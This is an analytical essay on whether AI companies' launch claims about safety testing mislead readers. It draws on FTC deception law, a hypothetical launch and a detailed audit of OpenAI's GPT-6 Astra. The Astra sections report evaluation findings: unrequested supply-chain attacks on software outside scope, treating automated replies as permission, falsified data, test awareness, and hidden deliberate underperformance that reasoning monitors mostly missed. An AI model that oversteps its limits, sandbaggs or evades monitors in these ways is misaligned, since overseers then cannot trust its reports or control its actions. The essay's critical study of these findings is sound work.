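In the index's defence, experts read the evidence before they grade it, and the results suggest that they don't simply reward length. Meta went from about one page on severe risks to a report of more than 150 pages, but its Risk Assessment grade rose only from D to D+. The reviewers also criticised companies for defining dangerous capabilities too narrowly and not explaining how they chose which risks to test. But the index can't replace checking whether a particular score supports a particular conclusion.

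### Writing to the indicators

Once a company knows what the graders look for, it can supply that and neglect the rest. The Future of Life Institute encourages this to some extent. The web page for the winter edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Among other things, it advised Meta to complete the survey. Meta did so in 2026, and its Information Sharing grade rose from D- to D+. xAI stopped answering, and its grade fell from C to D. Other changes probably contributed to both results, but answering the survey is one of the indicators.

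In the institute's press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called companies' participation in the survey "a win for transparency". This has some merit, because the survey produces facts that readers can use, such as how long outside testers had a model. And if a company hires an independent auditor only to get a better grade, the public still gains an audit. The problem is limited to indicators that a company can satisfy with little effort, such as signing a statement or filling in a form.

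OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored lower on the Transparency Index in 2025 than the year before, even though all three prepared their own reports for it.

### The graders' aims

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and companies score better on some of its indicators if they agree. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Another is the company's position on AI safety laws, and reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53. One of the seven panellists, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which sponsored that law. The report lists her affiliation, but individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether she graded that domain or how much her grade mattered.

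The institute also uses the results in its campaigning. When its president, Max Tegmark, presented the winter edition, he blamed the companies' dangerous course partly on a lack of regulation, The American Bazaar reported. The researchers behind the Transparency Index also hoped from the start that it would guide regulation, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. One of them, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses this and explains that the scores were final before he started and that a colleague reviewed his work.

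The institute replies that it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, gave them the same kinds of evidence about every company and averaged their grades. It also publishes the evidence, which is the best protection for sceptical readers because they can check, for example, whether xAI reported a test of AI research ability. They can also ignore the domains in which policy counts. On Risk Assessment alone, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both get C+, Meta gets D+ and xAI gets D-, which is almost the same order as in the overall ranking.

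## When a true statement about testing misleads

A company that ranks well for disclosure can still mislead readers with one true sentence in a launch post. Cigarette advertising provides an earlier example. *Reader's Digest* had a laboratory compare seven leading brands, and the laboratory found the differences too small to make any of them a healthier choice. Old Gold was lowest in nicotine, tars and resins by a trivial margin, and its maker advertised that an impartial test had ranked it lowest. In *P. Lorillard Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1950), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, that the advertisements were deceptive. The advertisements gave the ranking correctly, but almost anyone who read them would have concluded that Old Golds were less harmful.

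A true launch statement misleads by omission if ordinary readers would draw a false conclusion from it and the missing fact would matter to a decision they have to make. How much blame the company deserves depends on whether it knew the missing fact and whether it could have published it safely.

### What readers conclude

People usually infer more from a sentence than its literal meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that this is because listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and has told them as much as they need. In his best-known example, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The letter contains no criticism, but any reader will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy. Similarly, someone who reads that a company tested its new model will assume the company tested the version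 now on sale.

Grice also noticed that a speaker can cancel an implied claim by adding a few words. Readers can quickly check whether a sentence implies something that a missing fact contradicts by joining the two with "but". "We tested the model extensively, but we tested an earlier version" sounds natural because the first half implies that the released version was tested. "We tested the model extensively, but we started on a Tuesday" sounds odd because nobody would have assumed a different day.

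In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) judges an advertisement by its overall effect on a reasonable consumer. The company is responsible for a false interpretation if a significant minority of reasonable consumers share it, even if other reasonable interpretations are true. But it isn't responsible for foolish interpretations, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A consumer couldn't reasonably infer from "tested for safety" that a chatbot can never give a harmful answer. If a company writes for specialists, the FTC takes their knowledge into account, but launch posts are for everybody.

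In its statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC (1984) requires a company that advertises "tests prove" to have at least the evidence it mentions, plus any further evidence the advertisement implies. *Dietary Supplements*, an FTC guide for advertisers, gives the example of an advertisement claiming that "university studies prove" a mineral supplement can improve athletic performance. The seller needs real university studies, and readers will probably also assume that the studies used sound methods. By the same reasoning, "outside experts tested the model" implies that the experts had enough time and access to find a serious fault.

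The company must also have its evidence before it makes the claim. If it announces that it has tested a model but finishes the tests a month later, it has broken the rule even if the results are good, although the FTC may then decide not to sue. *Last Shill and “Test”-ament*, FTC advice to businesses, also warns against relying on extreme results unless the company makes it very clear that they are the best case. The same warning applies to a developer that publishes only the best score from many checkpoints.

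Some companies state their conclusion as a belief, such as "we believe the model is safe to release". In *Omnicare*, a case about what companies tell investors, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that an opinion can imply facts about the inquiry behind it, and that it misleads if the real facts are different. The law firm Seyfarth describes the Court's example of a company that states "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The Court also held that an honest opinion isn't misleading merely because the company knows of a fact that points the other way. A developer can therefore call a model safe in its judgement despite one worrying score, but it shouldn't imply that its judgement rests on tests it never ran.

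### Whether the missing fact matters

The FTC calls a fact material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it, and the agency generally treats safety claims as material. Conduct includes what people do with a product after buying it. If a clinic knew that a developer had tested only an earlier version of a chatbot, it might still buy the current version but add its own filter, or keep the chatbot away from patients for the first month.

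Consumer law is less helpful for the gravest risks, because many of the people exposed to them never buy the model or read about it. If a model makes a cyberattack on a hospital easier, the law can't protect the patients' choice of product, because they made none. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that people have special responsibilities to those who are vulnerable to their actions. If he is right, a developer's duty extends to people who can neither examine its model nor avoid the consequences. These people depend on officials, journalists and business customers, who read launch statements and decide whether to ask for more evidence. A missing fact therefore matters if it would change what any of those readers do, even if it would not make any ordinary user switch chatbots.

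The FTC usually treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because consumers can generally rely on expert opinions under common law. A developer knows far more than its readers about what it tested, so it can't fairly expect them to discount its assurances as mere opinion.

### Knowledge and safe disclosure

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. Readers will still, rightly, judge a company more harshly if it knew the missing fact. In a large company, though, the person who writes the launch post may not know which checkpoint the testers had. After the launch of o1, an OpenAI employee was unsure why the company hadn't better explained the mismatch between versions. Such ignorance excuses the writer more than the company, which could have asked its testers to check the post.

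If the missing fact is dangerous to publish, the company has a good reason to keep it secret, but it can still make a weaker claim. For example, if revealing which biological tests its model failed would help people who want to make a weapon, the company can keep those results private, but then it shouldn't announce that the model did well on its biological tests.

### Silence and half-truths

A company that makes no claim about testing is in a different position from one that makes an incomplete claim. The U.S. Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and it didn't discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel when it offered securities to the public. Its share price fell about 41% when it announced a drop in storage contracts, and an investor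 sued. The Court held unanimously that the securities rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, and tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

The decision concerns private lawsuits under one securities rule, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide when a statement becomes a misleading half-truth. The decision therefore supports the distinction but doesn't settle how to classify any particular launch post.

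The FTC makes a similar distinction for consumer products. In *International Harvester*, the FTC (1984) considered tractors whose hot fuel could spurt out when someone opened the tank. The manufacturer had known of a pattern of accidents since 1955. From 1963, its manuals for new tractors included a warning against opening a hot tank but didn't mention that fuel might spurt out, so readers took the warning less seriously. In 1980, it finally sent a full warning to about 630,000 customers. The FTC knew of twelve accidents with injuries among roughly 1.3 million tractors. One person died and eleven suffered burns.

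The agency decided that this was not deception. A company that sells a product implies that it is reasonably fit for use, and the tractors were, because accidents were so rare. The FTC also declined to treat pure omissions as deceptive. Buyers may have mistaken beliefs about almost anything, so sellers would have to correct an endless list of them, and a seller who says nothing about a subject often hasn't deliberately chosen to keep quiet. But the manufacturer still broke the law, because its failure to warn was unfair. The injuries were serious, a proper warning would have cost little in comparison, and farmers who didn't know the danger couldn't reasonably avoid it.

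Both parts of this decision are useful for judging AI launches. If a company releases a model without mentioning safety tests, readers at least know they have no information and can ask for some. Saying the model was "extensively tested" is worse in this respect because it persuades them they don't need to ask. But silence can do more harm if the danger is serious and only the company knows about it. A silent company may therefore pass the test for misleading statements and still fail in a duty to warn.

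A company can also mislead people by saying nothing. In the same decision, the FTC wrote that someone who sold a new car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour would have to disclose this, because buyers expect any car to reach 55. If safety reports become routine, people may assume that any major chatbot has passed basic tests. Releasing an untested one without comment would then mislead them. The FTC would probably want evidence that people do assume this. According to its 1983 statement, it once dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers took them for the handmade work of native Alaskans.

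### The companies' defences

Companies can reasonably say that a launch post is only a summary, and that including every detail would make it too long for most readers. This justifies leaving out details that refine a claim, but not details that change its meaning. The FTC applied much the same standard to Litton Industries, which advertised a survey of service technicians. Litton disclosed in fine print that it had surveyed only agencies it had authorised, and the FTC decided that this didn't correct the headline. The agency accepted fine print for a less important qualification in the same case. A launch post can usually leave the number of prompts in a safety test to the system card, but it should mention if the company tested a different model, which takes only a few words.

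A company may also reply that the details are available elsewhere or will be soon. Old Gold's maker went further than most AI companies do by giving readers the issue and page number of the *Reader's Digest* article, but the Fourth Circuit thought few would look it up. Later disclosure doesn't necessarily help either, because the FTC's view is that a deceptive first contact may break the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying. The defence works better if people have to read the details before acting. In one case, the FTC accepted that the text of an advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter the advertised contest without reading it. A business that studies the system card before signing a contract is in a similar position, but GPT‑4o's users had no card to read for the first 87 days.

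Readers recognize some claims as marketing, such as "our most delightful model yet", and the FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration of that kind. But it refused to excuse a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. The word "extensively" can likewise make the claim that a model was tested more believable. The FTC is also less concerned about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, since their makers want customers to come back. Users can judge a chatbot's prose by using it, but not whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

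Some companies reasonably complain that rivals who say less attract less criticism. Outsiders know how little time METR had with some of OpenAI's models partly because OpenAI published the dates, while comparable dates for Meta and xAI are missing. This unfairness doesn't make a misleading statement accurate, but critics should also mention the companies that disclosed nothing. Those companies do lose points for their silence in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index.

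The last defence is that full disclosure may help people misuse a model. As with safety reports, this is a good reason to withhold hazardous test questions, but not to withhold which version was tested or when. It can also justify withholding a list of dangers the company hasn't tested for, since an attacker could use it as a guide.

### How to avoid discouraging disclosure

If critics and regulators punish every imperfect statement, companies may publish less. The FTC noted this risk in *International Harvester*, where it wrote that a seller forced to disclose one fact may volunteer fewer others. A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose a detailed statement earns a company a benefit B in trust, but there is a probability q that someone finds fault with it, at a cost L. Staying silent costs C. The company does better to publish if

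B − qL > −C.

If B is 2, q is 0.3, L is 10 and silence is worth 0, publishing is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the company will stay silent. It will publish if silence is worth −2, or if protection for honest mistakes reduces q to 0.1. Raising the penalty L on its own makes silence more attractive. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why penalties for misleading statements work better alongside a duty to publish something. Companies can also make a vague claim, which earns some trust and is hard to prove wrong. Critics encourage such claims when they attack errors in detailed reports but ignore phrases like "rigorously tested".

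One remedy is to standardise the basic facts. The FTC did this for insulation because, according to its 1983 statement, buyers had no common measure for comparing products. Its rule prescribed a test method and required sellers to print the resulting figure in their advertising. No single figure could summarise the safety of an AI model, but every launch post could state in the same few lines which version was tested, when and by whom, what the testers found and what changed afterwards.

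Another remedy could borrow from American law on credit advertising. According to the FTC, advertisers generally don't have to disclose credit terms unless they make certain claims. A similar rule for AI could require any company that uses the word "tested" to state which version was tested and when. Some companies would respond by dropping the word, so the rule would have to accompany a basic reporting duty such as California's, which currently doesn't require either fact.

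Lawmakers could also go beyond California's good-faith exception and treat a company leniently if it corrects a mistake quickly and as prominently as it made the original claim. This would make it less risky for companies to publish details, without protecting those that leave a false impression uncorrected.

Regulators can also ask for the evidence behind a claim. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed a broad investigation of possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas that reportedly cover security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If those materials include claims about testing, the FTC could compare those claims with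 the testers' records, which outside readers can't do. When the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Larch launches a model called Larch 2, saying "We extensively tested Larch 2 for safety before launch." Its staff spent five days testing how much an earlier version could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the scores were below the company's limits. Larch then trained the model for two more weeks to improve its tool use and didn't repeat the tests.

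| Question | Answer for Larch 2 |
|---|---|
| What would an ordinary reader conclude? | Larch tested the model now on sale, and took its time |
| Is that conclusion false? | Yes about the version, and probably about the time |
| Would the missing fact matter? | Yes, because better tool use could make the model more helpful in a cyberattack |
| Did the company know? | Yes, since its own staff tested the model and then trained it further |
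| Could it have said so safely? | Yes, because the version and the number of days don't help an attacker |

The word "extensively" is a smaller problem than the version. Five days might be enough for a large team with good automated tests, so Larch could defend the word if it also disclosed how much work it did, but it has no such defence for the version.

Larch might be tempted to write "We tested representative checkpoints of Larch 2 during development." This is worse than it looks, because "representative" is a claim about how similar the versions are, which Larch never measured. An accurate version needs only 35 words:

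> We spent five days testing an earlier version of Larch 2 for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it scored below our limits. We then trained it further and have not repeated the tests.

The marketing department will probably want to cut the second sentence, which is good evidence that readers would care about it. Larch could rerun its automated cyberattack tests, perhaps overnight, and replace that sentence with the new result. It would still have to say that the biological results came from the earlier version.

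If Larch had instead only corrected a spelling mistake in the app's menu after the tests, the released model would be the one it had tested, and Larch could write "We tested Larch 2 for five days for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it scored below our limits."

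## A full check of one launch: GPT-6 Astra

Larch made its claim in a single sentence. OpenAI published far more about GPT‑6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing on 3 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, covers the model's hacking ability and the safeguards against it. On launch day OpenAI added the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, a short *Safety overview* (2026) and the very long *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card answers many of the six questions, but it also reports an awkward result that OpenAI left out of the overview.

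### From the first warning to the launch

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, Reuters reported. OpenAI had separately stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. On 28 August it restarted a large training run it had held back for longer. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

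The release began two days later with a limited number of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and programmers were to follow within days, according to the terms Willison quoted. OpenAI published the system card the same day, so there was no delay. By then, the public had known about the possible rating for 27 days.

### The versions and the test dates

OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it ran all its own tests on the exact version it released. It probably ran two of them on that version, because it built them after Astra had finished training. One measures whether the model accepts a refusal from a program that reviews its commands, and the other measures whether it respects warnings such as "access denied". The card doesn't say which version OpenAI used for most of the other tests.

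OpenAI is clearer about safeguards. It tested responses to harmful requests without the surrounding filters to measure the model's own behaviour. For the most advanced biology tests, it also used a version trained not to refuse, similar to the research-only GPT‑4o of 2024.

Among the outside testers, Apollo Research had what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version". OpenAI gives no measurements to support "representative", just as Larch had none. SecureBio had pre-release checkpoints with and without refusals, plus two configurations with safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model before release with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

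OpenAI gives no dates for its own tests, but a reader can narrow some of them down. It designed one test in response to the Hugging Face attack, which it traced to its own agents on 20 July, and reported the result on 1 September, leaving a window of about six weeks. Another test uses software flaws disclosed between June and August, so OpenAI probably ran at least part of it in August.

### How long the testers had

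Apollo had three days for testing, and for two of them it had fast access to a checkpoint whose reasoning it could read. AISI had a "limited amount of testing time" for its work on monitoring and couldn't finish the part in which Astra works as an agent. OpenAI gives no testing times for its own staff, SecureBio, the security firm Irregular, four unnamed private organisations that looked for jailbreaks, or Gray Swan, which tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other content.

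The company gives one measure of effort, an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours for part of its automated red teaming. This shows that the search was large, but not how long it took, because that depends on how many GPUs ran at once. With 10,000 GPUs, it would have taken 20 hours.

Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment, and OpenAI included that judgement in the card. The card has no outside evaluation of AI self-improvement, which METR had assessed for GPT‑5.6 Sol in June.

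### Whether the results support the ratings

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of these flaws from training, so it built a second test from more recent ones. Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts on that test, compared with 5.5% for GPT‑6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. In trials that experts supervised but did not guide, Astra also found and exploited unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

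Irregular's evidence is slightly weaker. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, while GPT‑5.6 Sol solved 34. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy ones rose from 14% to 63%. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the stricter rating, which obliged it to add safeguards, although a frightening rating also helps market the product as powerful.

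A later AISI test supports the rating. In December the institute reported that Astra had taken control of a simulated company network with no planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than intended.

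In biology, OpenAI gives the reasoning that its report on o3 lacked. It publishes a threshold for each of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and Astra exceeded three of them, so OpenAI treats it as High. Astra scored 63% on one set of 60 questions, below the 80% threshold, but it had declined to answer many of them. OpenAI sensibly counted the refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level, and its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the Critical thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

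The rating for AI self-improvement is harder to follow. Astra solved 78% of a set of real research bugs. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in the text.

OpenAI gives no number to support its final conclusion that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group and leadership relied on an internal report, and the public gets a summary. In the overview, OpenAI says that it monitors "all tool-using inference" by outside users for misaligned behaviour. The card usefully adds that the monitor can't automatically pause some requests from programmers, and that a harmful action may happen before it intervenes.

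### The claim that Astra is better aligned

OpenAI says in the overview that Astra "is better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol". In the announcement, it calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", a phrase it repeated the following week in a post for businesses, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. The card doesn't support the claim that Astra is the world's most aligned model, because it compares Astra's alignment only with that of OpenAI's own models.

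The comparison with GPT‑5.6 Sol has better support. In the test inspired by the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a decoy in the surrounding system. GPT‑5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's work. A monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and GPT‑5.6 Sol 73 times, a gap too large to plausibly be chance.

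The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, however, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less. Let T be the true number of incidents and r the share that the monitor catches. The ratio of true incidents is then

T(Astra)/T(Sol) = (34/73) × r(Sol)/r(Astra).

If the monitor catches the same share of incidents for both models, Astra misbehaves 47% as often as GPT‑5.6 Sol. If it catches 80% of GPT‑5.6 Sol's incidents but only 60% of Astra's, Astra misbehaves 62% as often. The advantage disappears only if the monitor catches more than twice as large a share of GPT‑5.6 Sol's incidents as of Astra's. That seems unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting data, so the improvement is probably real but may be smaller than the drop in flags.

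The models ranked in the opposite order in AISI's test. AISI placed them in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that others rely on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the software was outside the exercise. Help Net Security reported that GPT‑5.5 never completed one, while GPT‑5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time and Astra 29.2%. AISI published the finding on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

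These rates don't predict what customers will see. AISI ran its tests without the classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, though it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

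The instructions explain part of the difference from OpenAI's results. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs, down from 60 of 499. So Astra may respect stated limits better than GPT‑5.6 Sol but overstep unstated ones more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's decoy test also left the limit unstated. Perhaps Astra learned in training to leave the test system alone but not to be as careful with strangers' software.

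### What readers could have known at launch

Readers at launch could probably have learned about the attacks, but not how GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT‑5.6 Sol. The system card reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Its change log doesn't list this result as a later addition, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* seems to date from 8 September, the day before the first logged change. But the card doesn't give GPT‑5.6 Sol's rate, which counts against OpenAI's claim. It is also unclear why AISI's later rate of 29.2% is more than twice the card's. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI wrote the card, so the set-up may have changed. It is not established whether OpenAI knew GPT‑5.6 Sol's rate on 3 September.

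OpenAI's overview said Astra was stronger at "staying within its authorized scope" but left out AISI's finding. By the test for misleading omissions, this is the weakest statement of the launch. Most readers would conclude that Astra keeps to its task, although an outside tester had seen it attack third parties in about one run in eight. The finding would also have helped customers, because any of them can spell out the limits, which cut the rate by a factor of 30. OpenAI published the result in the card, and one more sentence would have fitted in the seven-point overview. Some press coverage was reassuring, such as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

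OpenAI corrected and extended the card openly, with a dated log. On 9 September it added that finding no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It also removed a chart that it considered confusing. On 22 September it revised Astra's health scores because it had run those tests with a wrong setting. A week later it launched dots, always-on agents powered by Astra, and published new tests of the same model in the new software, the kind of retesting that critics of GPT‑5.4 Pro had wanted. When OpenAI put ten tasks instead of five between the first and the last, moderate oversteps rose from 8.6% to 19.7% of samples. As of 20 October, the card still didn't include AISI's comparison with GPT‑5.6 Sol.

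### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI deserves most credit for its disclosures about Astra's written reasoning, which its monitors read for signs of misconduct. It reported the bad news in both the overview and the card. Astra can shape its reasoning on request far better than earlier models. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. It also needs less written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing out any steps, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT‑5.6 Sol. The day after the launch, Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that safety experts wanted to know how the model was achieving its results.

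OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT‑5.6 Sol's. OpenAI admits that if Astra tried this on its own, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". These results don't show that Astra does this without being told to.

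They do affect how far each rating can be trusted. Astra can't have hidden the hacking skills that earned it a Critical rating. Its ratings of below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement rest on low scores, which a model could also produce by deliberately underperforming. OpenAI nevertheless cites Astra's good results in alignment tests as its reason for confidence in releasing a model that is harder to monitor. But Astra showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, which weakens that argument.

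### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI writes in the opening of its announcement that Astra "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model on launch day. The two runs used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which it uses to compare companies. The 99.9% came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

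Both scores are real, and the higher one may be the better guide for customers who use the same features. But only the lower one can be compared with other companies' scores on the standard harness, and OpenAI's opening paragraph doesn't mention it. On that harness, Astra was still more than 37 points short of a perfect score, although the word "saturates" suggests that the test has nothing left to measure. The case is milder than Llama 4's because users could get the model that was tested. It also concerns ability, not safety.

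### The model OpenAI held back

On the day AISI published its findings, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the concern that current safeguards may not be enough for future models.

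This sounds much like the fault AISI found in GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released. The two decisions can be consistent if GPT‑6.1 overstepped more often, or did so despite explicit limits. Without rates for both models on the same tests, outsiders can't tell how much overstepping OpenAI accepts in a model it releases. Still, if the reports are right, a bad alignment result can now stop a release, whereas in early 2025 the company used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

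By December AISI was testing a successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, whose public version has guardrails against cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That test measured hacking ability, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem with scope.

### The completed check

| Question | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
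| Which model? | Two alignment tests built after training ended; Apollo had a "near-final" version; AISI had a pre-release version with cyber classifiers off | Partly stated; OpenAI doesn't confirm that it ran every test on the released version | High |
| Tested when? | No test dates in the card; one test falls between 20 July and 1 September | Not stated, though some tests were recent | Medium |
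| For how long? | Apollo had three days; AISI had "limited" time | Not stated for OpenAI and most outside testers | High |
| By whom? | OpenAI, AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed organisations | Broad outside testing, but none listed for self-improvement | High |
| With what result? | Serious flags: 34 for Astra, 73 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. AISI's simulated attacks: 29.2% against 6.3% | Better than GPT‑5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, worse in AISI's | High for the figures, low for what they predict in real use |
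| Supporting what conclusion? "Critical in cybersecurity" | OpenAI's tests, Irregular's, and AISI's in December | Supported | High |
| "Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk" | Public summary of an internal report | Outsiders can't check it | High |
| "Better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" | OpenAI's and Apollo's tests in favour, AISI's against | Too broad; true of many tests, but the overview omits a relevant failure | Medium |
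| Could launch readers have known of AISI's result? | 60 of 499 runs in the card; comparison published on 28 September | The attacks, probably yes; the comparison, no | Medium |
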